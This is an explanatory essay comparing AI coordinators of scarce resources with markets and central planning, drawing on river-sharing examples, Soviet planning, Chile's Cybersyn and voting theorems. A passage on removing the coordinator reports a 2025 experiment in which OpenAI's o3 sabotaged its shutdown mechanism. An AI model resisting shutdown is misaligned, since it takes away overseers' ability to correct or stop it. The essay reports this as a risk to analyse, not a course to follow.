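# AI-coordinated resource allocation and conflict prevention, compared with markets and central planning

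## What an AI coordinator would do, and the terms needed to compare it

AI-coordinated resource allocation means using artificial intelligence to decide who gets how much of something scarce, such as water, electricity, food or money. Most societies mix two older methods. In a market, people buy and sell at prices they agree on. Under central planning, one authority sets quantities or prices. An AI coordinator is an AI system, or a connected set of them, that decides or steers allocation among many parties from one point of control. It could work much like a planner or an auctioneer. The question is whether it could allocate resources, and prevent conflict over them, more safely and efficiently than markets or human planners do.

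Economists debated central planning between the 1920s and the 1940s, with Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek against it and Oskar Lange for it. The debate resumed in August 2026, when Martin Sandbu suggested in the Financial Times that AI could make a planned socialist economy realistic for the first time. The International Network for Democratic Economic Planning (INDEP) reprinted an extract in *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). Streetwise Professor's blog reply, *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, rejected the idea outright.

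The question is also practical, because AI systems already work alone for long stretches and spend people's money. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation organisation METR, defines an AI agent's "time horizon" as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the agent completes with a given reliability. In March 2025 the horizon at 50% reliability was about an hour. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an office market in which copies of its AI model Claude traded real belongings for 69 employees. The agents struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without human sign-off. In December 2026 OpenAI opened its Dots assistants, which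 can make purchases for their users, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

Each of these agents works for a single user. A coordinator would have to deal with many parties who want the same thing.

### A river that two towns share

Suppose two towns draw from one river. Each day 100 units of water reach the upper town, and a side stream adds 20 units before the lower town. An allocation is a list of who gets how much. The river limits the possible allocations, because the upper town can never take more than 100 units a day. The first unit is worth $100 to the upper town and $140 to the lower town, which has orchards to water. Each additional unit is worth $1 less to the town that uses it than the one before. These figures are imaginary and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

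Tradable rights are one way to divide the water, but somebody must first settle who owns it. In *The geometric adjudication of water rights in international rivers*, Martínez and Moreno-Ternero (2026) express the competing legal principles as formulas. Under absolute territorial sovereignty, a user may keep all the water that enters the river on its own land, so the upper town starts with 100 units and the lower town with 20. Under unlimited territorial integrity, nobody may alter the flow to those below, so all 120 units go to the lower town. The compromise is a family of rules in which each user keeps a fixed fraction γ of the water at its disposal and passes on the rest. With two towns, the upper one gets 100γ and the lower one gets 20 + 100(1 − γ), so a γ of one half gives them 50 and 70. For three or more users, Martínez and Moreno-Ternero proved that only this family meets four conditions,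 one of which is that a change in inflow at one place never alters the shares of users above it.

If the towns can trade and the upper town owns 100 units, its last unit is worth almost nothing to it, while the lower town would pay up to $120 for one more. Both gain from further sales until an extra unit is worth $60 to each, which happens when the upper town has 40 units and the lower town has 80. The 60 units sold were worth $1,800 to the upper town and are worth $5,400 to the lower town, so any total payment between those sums leaves both better off. At $60 a unit, the payment is $3,600 and each town gains $1,800.

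Economists call an allocation Pareto efficient when no change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. If the towns can pay each other, the 40–80 split is Pareto efficient and the 100–20 split is not. If they can't, both splits are Pareto efficient, because giving one town more water would leave the other worse off. Pareto efficiency does not measure fairness. If the lower town had owned the whole river, it would have sold 40 units to the upper town and the split would still have been 40–80, but the upper town would have paid the lower town.

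Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, restate the two theorems behind this pattern. Under idealised conditions, a competitive market reaches a Pareto efficient allocation, and a market can reach any Pareto efficient allocation if someone first redistributes what people own. *Fair allocation of riparian water rights* (2024) recommends much the same order for real rivers, with a fair assignment of rights first, made without regard to anyone's preferences, and a market second.

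A deal between the two towns may affect other people. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) models one on the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia, where heavy withdrawals by upstream farmers hurt the crops of farmers downstream and shrink the fish stock in the lake at the river's end. If our river ends in such a lake, the towns can strike a deal that suits them both but ruins the fishers. Giving the fishers their own water rights would include them in the negotiation.

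The second arrangement is quotas, where a river authority sets the shares itself. It could order the 40–80 split without haggling, or hold some water back for the lake. To do so, it must know what water is worth to each town, which is private information, meaning that one party knows it and others cannot observe it directly. Suppose the authority asks, and the lower town claims that its first unit is worth $180 instead of $140. The authority believes this and assigns 20 units to the upper town and 100 to the lower. The lower town gains $1,000 from the lie, and the upper town loses $1,400.

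A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report or bid into an allocation and payments. "Tell us your needs and we will divide the water" is a mechanism, but it is a bad one here because the lower town loses nothing by exaggerating its needs.

Even with honest reports, the authority needs to know what it is aiming for. A social welfare function is a rule that combines many people's preferences or well-being into one ranking of outcomes. Adding up the dollar values is one such rule, and it favours the 40–80 split. Ranking outcomes by how well the worse-off town does is another, and it favours 80–40, which gives each town water worth $4,800. Here are the main splits, before any payments:

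| Division of the 120 units | Upper town | Lower town | Worth to upper | Worth to lower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its own inflow | 100 | 20 | $5,000 | $2,600 | $7,600 |
| All water passes downstream | 0 | 120 | $0 | $9,600 | $9,600 |
| Upper town passes on half | 50 | 70 | $3,750 | $7,350 | $11,100 |
| Greatest total value | 40 | 80 | $3,200 | $8,000 | $11,200 |
| Best result for the worse-off town | 80 | 40 | $4,800 | $4,800 | $9,600 |

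The third arrangement is an AI coordinator. It would use river gauges, snow sensors and satellite pictures of the crops to estimate what each town needs, then assign the flows, every hour if necessary. Suppose a dry day halves both inflows. If the upper town has a quota of 40 units, fixed months earlier, the lower town gets 20, and the water is worth $5,800 in all. A coordinator with accurate estimates would give the upper town 10 units and the lower town 50, raising the total to $6,700. But how much the coordinator adds depends on what it replaces. A planner who had set the upper town's quota at one third of the flow would get $6,600 without a computer, and towns that traded again that morning could reach 10 and 50 by themselves.

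### Four degrees of centralisation

"AI coordinator" covers systems with very different amounts of power. The weakest only give advice. *Probabilistic seasonal streamflow forecasting across California's snow-fed basins through agentic discovery* (Lopez-Gomez, Brenner and Schneider, 2026) describes a forecasting system for 23 California watersheds, built by AI agents under human guidance. In tests on the years 2021 to 2025, its forecasts of April–July runoff had lower errors than the state's official forecasts, by 36% in February, 18% in March and 27% in April. Better forecasts are valuable to reservoir operators, but people still decide who gets the water.

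An AI that clears bids has more influence. Each town would submit a schedule of the prices at which it would buy or sell each additional unit of water, and the system would compute a compatible set of trades. The towns would still state what water is worth to them, and the system would match their bids under rules that someone else wrote.

An AI that adjusts prices sets a price centrally, and the towns respond with the amount they want. At $40 a unit, the upper town would want 60 units and the lower town 100, which is more than the river holds. The system raises the price until, at $60, they want 40 and 80. Economists have long used an imaginary auctioneer like this in their models, as Streetwise Professor explains, and Lange wanted planners to do the auctioneer's job. The towns still choose how much to buy, but whoever sets the price has a good deal of control.

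At the far end, the AI commands quantities or holds force. *Gym4ReaL* (2025) is a set of test environments for reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. In one environment, a simulated dam, the agent's only action is to choose how much water to release. Its reward has separate terms for meeting daily demand, preventing overflow and avoiding shortage over time. Several programs can also share command. *MARLIN* (Fu, Lin and Xiong, 2025) uses many learning agents for networks of reservoirs, which need both local management and coordination. If the same system also held force, it could shut off a town's pumps, or direct police or weapons, when the town disobeyed.

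### Why preventing conflict is an allocation question

The upper town might ignore its quota, and the lower town might send people to break open the sluice. Most of the rules for sharing the river are also meant to prevent that fight. Martínez and Moreno-Ternero apply their rules to the Nile, where upstream and downstream countries have long been in dispute, and calculate what fraction each country would have to keep for such a rule to produce the present division.

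Fighting destroys part of what the two sides dispute, which gives them a reason to settle. Say control of the river is worth $10,000, each town has an even chance of winning a fight, and damage to canals and pumps would leave the winner with $8,000. Each town can then expect $4,000 from fighting. Both would do better under any peaceful division of the $10,000 that gives each more than $4,000, so a town's share could fall anywhere between $4,000 and $6,000.

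The deal can still fail if the towns disagree about who would win. If the upper town believes its chance of winning is 80%, it expects $6,400 from a fight. The lower town still expects $4,000, so no division of $10,000 satisfies both. Strength is also private information, and each town has reason to overstate its own. There may also be a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it later. For example, the lower town may doubt a promise that the upper town could break as soon as it finishes a bigger dam. An AI coordinator might help by finding a division, checking claims about strength, or enforcing the agreement, and these tasks require very different amounts of power.

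### Five tests for every case

One basis for comparison is whether a system gets the facts it needs. Hayek's knowledge problem is the argument that the facts needed for good allocation are scattered, local and often unspoken, so no centre can hold them all. A lower-town farmer may know from the look of the leaves that the trees will survive another dry week. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model this argument with a headquarters and two local managers. In the model, λ is the factor by which joint direction from headquarters raises the value of a manager's effort, and α is the fraction of that effort's value that the manager could realise without headquarters. When all the assets can change hands, λ > 1 + 3α is a sufficient, though not necessary, condition for central ownership to produce more in total. If α is 0.2, this condition requires joint direction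 to raise the value of effort by more than 60%. If the manager's knowledge cannot be transferred, local ownership produces more. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to weaken the case for local control by turning more of this knowledge into transferable data. How far that has happened needs to be checked case by case.

One basis for comparison is whether people have reason to report honestly. The rules let the lower town gain from a false claim, and a faster computer would have assigned the same wrong shares sooner. Sensors reduce the need to ask people what they need, but a town that knows the system infers need from past use still has a reason to use more water than it needs.

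Somebody has to choose the coordinator's goal, such as whether to prefer the 40–80 split or the 80–40 split. Engineers make a similar choice when they decide how much each term in a dam's reward should count. Setting the goal is also technically difficult because, as Hadfield and Koh point out, designers can never specify a reward completely, so even though AI agents optimise, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". The political difficulty predates AI. Acemoglu (2023) recalls the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, in which Stalin had sufficient information and used it to extract as much grain as possible.

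A system may fail by stopping, or by continuing to run but getting things wrong, which is harder to notice. California's official April forecasts, for example, were too high on average in 22 of the 23 watersheds that Lopez-Gomez and colleagues studied. When many users rely on one forecast, they can all promise water that never arrives. So it matters how far an error spreads, who can spot it, and whether the towns can still get water in the meantime.

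One term of comparison is whether people can remove the coordinator. A council may have the legal right to switch it off but be unable to, because nobody remembers how to run the gates by hand. Removal is harder if the system controls the gates, the records and the penalties. The AI may also interfere with its own removal. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down.

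## Planned economies and their computers: the Soviet Union and Chile

The Soviet Union had about 12 million different products and close to 50,000 industrial establishments in 1983, according to the economist Alec Nove, whom Cosma Shalizi quotes in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). Soviet planners decided what most of these establishments should make and which materials they should receive. Chile tried a much smaller project between 1971 and 1973, with very little computing power and a network of telex machines. In both countries some people hoped that computers would make planning work, but both ran into problems that economists had been arguing about since 1920.

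### Mises, Lange and Hayek

In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist economy could not calculate rationally. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) breaks his argument into three steps. If nobody can own factories, machines or land privately, there is no market for them. Without a market, they have no prices that reflect how scarce they are. Without those prices, nobody can tell which way of making something is cheapest.

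Mises granted that planners meant well and already knew which final goods people wanted, as Dapprich and Greenwood explain in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (2024). They would still have to choose how to make those goods. One of his examples, which Cottrell and Cockshott (1993) cite in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, is building a railway. Suppose it could go through a mountain or around it, and the tunnel would take more labour and explosives while the detour would take more steel and land. A private builder could compare what each route would cost, but a planner without prices would have only the quantities of labour, materials and land. Mises considered counting everything in hours of labour instead, but objected that this ignores the scarcity of natural resources.

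Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board, rather than a market, could set the prices by trial and error. In the economist Robert Heilbroner's summary, which Boettke and colleagues quote, the board only has to watch its warehouses. It lowers a good's price when stocks pile up and raises it when they run down too fast. The price-setting coordinator on the river arrived at $60 a unit in the same way. Lange kept ordinary markets for consumer goods and for jobs. Enrico Barone had shown in 1908 that planners could in principle calculate an efficient plan by solving a large set of equations, and Lange's board would reach the answer without writing the equations down. By 1967 Lange was thinking of computers, and described the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

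Friedrich Hayek's 1945 objection, the knowledge problem, was that Barone's equations can be solved only if somebody already has the numbers to put into them. Firms find out which production methods are efficient by trying them against competitors, and which methods are efficient keeps changing. Hayek's examples of people who use local knowledge include a shipper who decides on the spot how to move a cargo and a trader who earns a living from local differences in commodity prices.

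Lange's rule works much better for a standard grade of coal than for a machine built to order, because nobody keeps a stock of such machines for the board to watch. It cannot be applied to a product that does not exist yet. According to Cottrell and Cockshott, prominent economists of the early postwar years thought that Lange had won the debate, but in the 1980s Don Lavoie and others replied that he had solved a problem with fixed tastes and technology, while Mises and Hayek were asking how an economy adapts when these change. Computers clearly help solve the equations. The dispute is over whether they can also help supply the information the equations require, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to do. Dapprich and Greenwood consider that question open, since the answer depends on what the technology can do.

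### Balancing a plan by hand

Gosplan, the Soviet state planning committee, relied on "material balances" rather than Barone's equations or Lange's prices. For each major product, officials listed the sources (output, stocks and imports) on one side and the uses (industry, investment, households and exports) on the other, then adjusted the figures until the two sides matched. Correcting one balance upset others, because making more steel required more coal, and mining more coal required more steel for equipment.

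Suppose households and builders need 50 tons of coal and 80 tons of steel. Making a ton of steel uses half a ton of coal, and digging a ton of coal uses a fifth of a ton of steel. If the planners order only 50 and 80 tons, they leave out the coal and steel that the mills and mines consume. Adding the inputs for those orders brings the plan to 90 tons of each. But the extra output needs inputs too, so a second correction brings it to 95 tons of coal and 98 of steel, and a third to 99 of each. The figures settle at 100 tons each.

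Wassily Leontief, a Russian-born economist who worked in the United States, put the whole chain into one equation:

x = Ax + d

Here x is the list of total outputs, d is the list of final demands, and A is a table showing how much of each product goes into a unit of every other, so Ax is what industry uses up in production. The solution is x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where I is the matrix version of the number 1. It is meaningful only if the economy can produce more than it consumes in production. According to *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026), it is enough for the "spectral radius" of A to be below 1, which means that the repeated rounds of extra inputs eventually shrink towards zero. In our example, a ton of steel needs half a ton of coal, which in turn needs only a tenth of a ton of steel, so the rounds shrink quickly.

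Gosplan's officials, working by hand, could carry such corrections through only a few rounds. If planned supply still fell short, they often cut what was left for households or told factories to use less material per unit. Soviet economists built their first input–output table in 1960, but it distinguished only 157 products, which Cottrell and Cockshott consider too few for practical planning. The mathematician Leonid Kantorovich likewise complained that Leontief's input–output tables lump together very different goods. The data were also poor. *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog post based on books about Soviet planning, cites a researcher who complained of spending 90% of the time cleaning data and 10% on modelling.

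### Kantorovich's prices without a market

Leontief's equation assumes only one recipe for each product and an unlimited supply of workers. In 1939 Kantorovich published a way to choose between products and recipes when resources are scarce. The method is now called linear programming, and it won him a share of the 1975 Nobel prize in economics.

Take an economy that makes x units of tools and y units of machines. Planners have decided that a unit of tools is worth 3 points and a unit of machines 5. Each unit of either takes one unit of labour. Tools take one unit of steel and machines take three. With 4 units of labour and 6 of steel, the problem is:

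maximise 3x + 5y, subject to x + y ≤ 4 (labour), x + 3y ≤ 6 (steel), and x, y ≥ 0

If a problem like this has a best plan, at least one corner of the set of possible plans achieves it, so we need to check only the corners. Making only tools gives x = 4 and a value of 12, with steel left over. Making only machines gives y = 2 and a value of 10, with some workers idle. The corner where labour and steel both run out is x = 3 and y = 1, with a value of 14.

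Doubling the labour limit gives 2x + 2y ≤ 8, and adding the steel limit, x + 3y ≤ 6, gives 3x + 5y ≤ 14, so no plan can do better than 14. The multipliers, 2 for labour and 1 for steel, are the shadow prices, meaning the gain in the plan's objective from one more unit of a scarce resource. A fifth unit of labour would raise the value from 14 to 16, and a seventh unit of steel would raise it from 14 to 15. These prices hold only within limits. Once there are 6 units of labour, for example, there is no steel for more workers to use, and the shadow price of labour drops to zero.

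Shadow prices directly answer Mises, because they let a planner compare methods of production without anyone having to own or sell anything. Suppose an engineer proposes a new way to make tools, with half as much labour but 2.5 units of steel. At the shadow prices, the inputs are worth 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 points and the unit they produce is worth 3, so the planner should refuse. The planner could compare the tunnel and the detour in the same way.

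But people had to supply the numbers for the calculation. The planners chose the 3 and the 5, and the factories reported how much labour and steel they had. Kantorovich avoided setting the values by fixing the proportions of the final goods and maximising the output of that mix. As Shalizi points out, the planners then have to choose the mix.

If one plant hides a unit of labour, the planners believe they have 3 units instead of 4. Their best plan is then 1.5 units of tools and 1.5 of machines, worth 12. The economy loses 2 points, which is the shadow price of labour. The hidden labour can't make up the loss later, because the new plan has already used all the steel.

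### Why Soviet managers hid what they had

Soviet managers had good reasons to hide labour and materials. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) summarises the incentives that Francis Spufford portrays in his novel *Red Plenty*. Managers who missed a target could fear death under Stalin, and demotion or transfer to a backwater province in later years. Those who exceeded their targets received promotions, posts in Moscow and cash bonuses. If superiors counted only units, a manager would also do better to produce ten million defective products than slightly fewer excellent ones.

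Planners usually based each year's target on the previous year's result. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because targets moved up easily and rarely came down. For example, a factory with a target of 100 tons might be able to make 110. If it makes 110, it earns a larger bonus once, but its next target may be 110, which leaves no margin for a broken machine or a late delivery. A careful manager therefore makes 102 tons and doesn't tell the planners that the factory could make more.

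The Hungarian economist János Kornai described a related problem, the soft budget constraint. A firm has a soft budget if it expects the state to cover its losses through subsidies, easy credit or lower taxes. Soft budgets weaken any attempt to control firms with shadow prices. A charge of 2 points for every worker on its books would give the plant a reason to release an idle one, but if the ministry later refunded the charge, the plant might as well keep the worker in reserve. Factories likewise hoarded materials because suppliers often delivered late, and the hoarding made shortages worse for everyone else.

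Shalizi says there is "no good mathematical way" to deal with people who lie to planners about their resources. That is true of linear programming, which takes its inputs as given, but economists have designed rules under which people do better by reporting honestly. The next section covers the limits of those rules.

Economists around Kantorovich hoped to use his shadow prices more widely. In *Red Plenty*, they want the state to compute these prices, set actual prices to match, and let enterprises trade as they like within their budgets. Soviet leaders never came close to doing this.

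### Glushkov's national network

Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed a far more centralised system. From 1962 he promoted a national computer network, later known by its Russian initials as OGAS, to collect economic data and manage the plan. His design had a main centre in Moscow, about 200 centres in other large cities and as many as 20,000 local sites. He also wanted electronic payments to replace cash, but dropped this early because it was too controversial.

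The network would have let its operators see clearly what every ministry was doing. The Ministry of Finance and the Central Statistical Administration, which had their own claims on economic data, were among the network's opponents. In October 1970 the Politburo declined to fund the full project and approved a reduced programme. Ministries then built their own computer systems, many of which couldn't exchange data with each other.

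The Soviet Union never built OGAS, so the project cannot prove that computerised planning fails or that it would have saved the Soviet economy, though people sometimes cite it for one claim or the other. It does show that a coordinator can fail before it calculates anything, when the organisations that hold the data do not want to share them.

It is also unclear what the network could have computed. A character in the novel *Red Plenty* recalls a paper that estimated Glushkov's scheme, with 50 million variables and 5 million constraints, would take about a hundred million years to compute. That figure should not be treated as a historical estimate, but Soviet specialists did worry about the size of the problem. Computer scientist Paul Cockshott's 1990 paper *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* repeats one Soviet economist's claim that solving the equations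 for Ukraine's plan alone would take the whole population of the world millions of years.

### Cybersyn and the strike of October 1972

Chile's project, Cybersyn, was more modest, and it did operate for a time. Salvador Allende's government had taken over many companies and needed to manage them. In 1971 Fernando Flores, an official at the state development agency, invited the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help. Beer worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems use feedback to control themselves.

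Factories sent figures on output, raw materials and other matters to Santiago by telex, a network of teleprinters. Software on a mainframe compared each new figure with the pattern of earlier ones and flagged unusual changes. The factory would have some time to fix the problem itself before the alert went to the next level of management. Beer's team also built a prototype operations room with seven chairs and large wall displays, but it never went into regular use. Unlike Kantorovich's single optimal plan, Cybersyn was, in Fernández Salguero's description, a feedback system that collected data in many places, passed only selected problems upwards and left decisions to people.

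In October 1972 truck owners went on strike against the government, and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Chile depended heavily on trucks for food and fuel. The government used the telex network to find out where supplies were short, which roads were open and which trucks were still available, and to send those trucks where they were needed. The strike ended in early November, after Allende brought military commanders into his cabinet. The armed forces overthrew him on 11 September 1973, and the project ended with his government.

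The strike is good evidence that fast communication helps in an emergency. It is much weaker evidence for computerised planning, because the government relied mainly on the telex lines and the people reading the messages, and made little use of the statistical software. We also cannot tell how much the network contributed to the government's survival that month, since the army, volunteers and drivers who kept working all helped too. The dispute was about who should control the economy. Better logistics helped the government hold out but did not produce a settlement both sides could accept.

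### How long a national plan takes to compute

Even if everyone reports honestly and all the data arrive, a computer may not be able to find the best plan. This problem is the main subject of Shalizi's 2012 essay.

Shalizi starts from the best general guarantee then known for linear programming. With n quantities to choose, m constraints and an acceptable error of ε, the number of arithmetic steps is proportional to:

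(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

If the constraints grow along with the quantities, the computing time for n quantities rises roughly as n^3.5. A plan with a thousand times as many quantities takes about 30 billion times as long. In 2012 a good commercial program could handle 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, which Shalizi generously rounds down to one second. That allows one variable for each of Nove's 12 million products, but a plan has to treat the same product in different places as different quantities, because a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow. With a thousand places there are 12 billion quantities, and the calculation takes about a thousand years. As far as anyone knew, computing only the shadow prices and leaving the quantities to the factories was no easier.

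Cottrell and Cockshott had reached a very different figure in 1993. They considered solving Leontief's equation with 10 million products on a mid-1980s supercomputer that could carry out 200 million instructions a second.

| Method | Number of steps grows as | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the equations exactly | n³ | About 1.5 million years |
| Approximate the answer in 20 rounds | 20 × n² | About 3 years |
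| Do the same, but skip inputs that a product does not use | 20 × 100 × n | About 17 minutes |

The rounds in the second and third methods work like the coal and steel corrections above. The last method is so much faster because most products use few others directly. P2P Foundation's *Labour Algorithms* notes, for example, that yogurt plays no part in making steel. Cottrell and Cockshott assume an average of 100 direct inputs per product, so the computer can ignore almost all of the table.

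The two estimates differ mainly because they are about different problems. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, a reply to readers who had brought up Cockshott's 1990 paper, Shalizi (2012) points out that solving such equations only adds up the resources a plan requires. Somebody must already have decided how much of everything to produce and which method to use for each product. In the example with tools and machines, that decision was the entire problem. At best, planners would have to repeat the calculation many times while searching for a good plan.

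Shalizi is right about the mathematics, but Cottrell and Cockshott do have a way to choose which goods to produce. In their scheme, workers receive certificates for the hours they work and spend them on consumer goods. The planners raise the price of anything in short supply, much as Lange proposed. If people will pay more for a product than the labour it contains, the next plan includes more of it. The basic test for a production method is how little labour it uses. This avoids Kantorovich's harder problem, but it brings back Mises's objection about natural resources. If no amount of work can increase our 6 units of steel, counting labour alone would favour the tool-making method that uses more steel, which the shadow prices rejected. Cottrell and Cockshott believe they can answer this objection.

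A later exchange was about distributing finished goods. In 2013 the economist Lucas Engelhardt calculated that the world's 500 fastest supercomputers would need about 10¹⁹ years to divide 80,000 goods among 6 billion people in a way that maximised their total satisfaction. Cottrell (2021), in *Critique of Engelhardt on planning*, found a method that he estimated would take five minutes on a machine with a fraction of that power. He also called it absurd to suppose planners could know everyone's preferences in such detail, and noted that markets do not maximise total satisfaction either. Cwik and Engelhardt (2023), in *Revisiting the Computation Problem*, replied that Cottrell had treated the value of each good as independent of the others, whereas a baseball bat, for example, is worth more to someone who has a ball.

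By Cwik and Engelhardt's count of arithmetic steps, allowing for such links multiplies the work by about 60,000 for 80,000 goods. If the number of rounds stays the same, the calculation would take about seven months instead of five minutes, or five hours on a computer a thousand times faster. They still conclude that supercomputers are too weak, partly because the real number of goods is much larger. But their count includes an effect of every good on the value of every other, even for goods that have little to do with each other, such as baseball bats and cement. Leaving out the links that don't matter would save a lot of time, as it did for yogurt and steel.

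### What faster computers and better algorithms change

Computers can already solve smaller versions of this problem easily. Samothrakis (2020) reports in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* that an ordinary computer could plan for up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods. A reader commenting on Shalizi's essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* pointed out that its thousand-year estimate assumed a desktop machine, and that supercomputers were far faster. At the speeds the reader gave, a supercomputer would finish the calculation in less than a day if it could divide the work perfectly. Shalizi doubts that it could, because an economy does not easily break up into separate parts; almost every industry competes for the same workers, for example.

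The larger difficulty is that computing time rises faster than the number of quantities in the plan. If time rises as n^3.5, where n is that number, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about seven times as many quantities in the same time. Planners who distinguish goods by date as well as by place, because fresh milk next month is no substitute for fresh milk today, will use up that gain very quickly.

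In November 2026 AI also produced a better algorithm, at least in theory. Mathematicians had known for decades that linear programming is "weakly polynomial", as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The number of steps stays below some fixed power of the problem's size, but that size includes the number of digits in the data, so the bound rises if planners measure their steel to more decimal places. For a strongly polynomial algorithm, the bound on arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Whether one exists was a major open question in optimisation until OpenAI released one on 24 November, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*.

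This matters a good deal to mathematicians but little to planners. Shalizi's argument rested on the number of steps growing as the 3.5 power of the problem's size. It never depended on linear programming being impossible, and extra precision already took little computation. A strongly polynomial algorithm can have any fixed power, so one whose steps grow as n^50 would also qualify. A faster practical algorithm would let planners solve larger problems, but they still would not know how many workers a plant is hiding.

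Real production is often not linear, either. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and much of its fuel whether it carries one passenger or a hundred. Linear programming cannot handle fixed costs like these, and there is no fast general method for problems that include them. Shalizi adds that fixed costs also cause trouble for markets, because they favour large firms and can lead to monopoly.

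A planner must also choose an objective, which took two weights in the tools-and-machines plan but would take millions in a national one. Citizens could vote on a summary, but officials or a computer would still have to fill in the details, which also involve judgements about what matters. Private firms avoid this difficulty because they can aim for profit. In his notebook *Planned Economies* (2021), Shalizi therefore distinguishes planning a whole economy from the planning that firms and governments do inside one, which he considers unavoidable. He also criticises the market's objective because it gives the wishes of the rich more weight than the needs of the poor. Samothrakis, who favours planning, concedes that the argument about knowledge is "still very valid", since a planner may not know what to compute.

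Fernández Salguero compared planning and markets by simulating an invented economy with 150 sectors and 140 firms. A loss score combined eleven kinds of harm, including unmet needs, inequality and pollution. Over ten simulated worlds, the planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.31 for a market and 0.27 for a market with added trading and hedging. Fernández Salguero warns against reading this as evidence for planning. The planner could use the full table of inputs while the firms could not, about 41% of sectors in a typical world had no firm at all, and the program set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero.

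## What voting and incentive theorems imply for any coordinator

Even if a coordinator had unlimited computing power and could solve Kantorovich's problem for any number of goods, somebody would still have to choose its objective, and plants would still have reasons to hide workers. Since the 1950s, economists and mathematicians have proved theorems about how far any set of rules can overcome these two problems. The proofs don't depend on who or what applies the rules, so the theorems apply equally to markets, human planners and AI.

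### Three regions vote on a water plan

Suppose three regions share a river and can afford one project. They could build a dam, repair the canals or send more water to the lake at the river's end. They rank the projects like this:

| Region | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlands | Dam | Canals | Lake |
| Plains | Canals | Lake | Dam |
| Coast | Lake | Dam | Canals |

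Each of the three regions ranks the three projects consistently. The highlands and the coast prefer the dam to the canals, the highlands and the plains prefer the canals to the lake, and the plains and the coast prefer the lake to the dam. Whichever project wins, two of the three regions would rather have a different one.

Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. If the regions first vote between the dam and the canals, the dam wins but then loses to the lake. If they start with the canals and the lake, the dam wins in the end, and if they start with the lake and the dam, the canals do. An AI that only drew up the agenda could therefore decide the result, even though the regions cast every vote.

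In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether a better rule could avoid this. He wanted one that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list his conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- The collective ranking covers every option and contains no cycles.
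- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on what they think of C.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. One person's preferences then always become the collective ones, whatever anybody else wants.

Majority voting breaks the second condition. Most practical voting rules give up the fourth, so the winner can depend on the rule. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, four voters rank three options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. An instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Majorities also prefer B to C and C to A, which forms a cycle. Ranked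 pairs ignores the narrowest majority in it, A over B, and picks B. A computer can run all three methods in an instant, but it cannot determine from the results which method to use.

Markets avoid Arrow's problem because they do not rank outcomes for society as a whole. They start from what people own, so somebody first has to decide who owns what, as with the two towns on the river. If people decide this by voting, Arrow's theorem applies to the vote.

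### If well-being can be compared

Arrow's conditions use only rankings. Suppose the coordinator could also measure how much each project would improve life in each region, compared with doing nothing, on one common scale:

| Project | Highlands | Plains | Coast | Total | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 10 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 1 |
| Canals | 5 | 6 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| Lake | 1 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 1 |

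These figures fit the regions' rankings, but using them removes the cycle. Ranking the options by total gain puts the dam first, while ranking them by the gain to the region that benefits least puts the canals first. Either rule gives a consistent ranking without a dictator, so comparable measurements offer a way past Arrow's theorem.

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring how strongly each person feels is not enough unless the scales are comparable between people. If we double every figure for the plains, their ranking and the relative strength of their preferences stay the same. But the canals now total 20 and the dam 16, so the winner changes. The total means something only if a point for the plains is worth the same as a point for the highlands.

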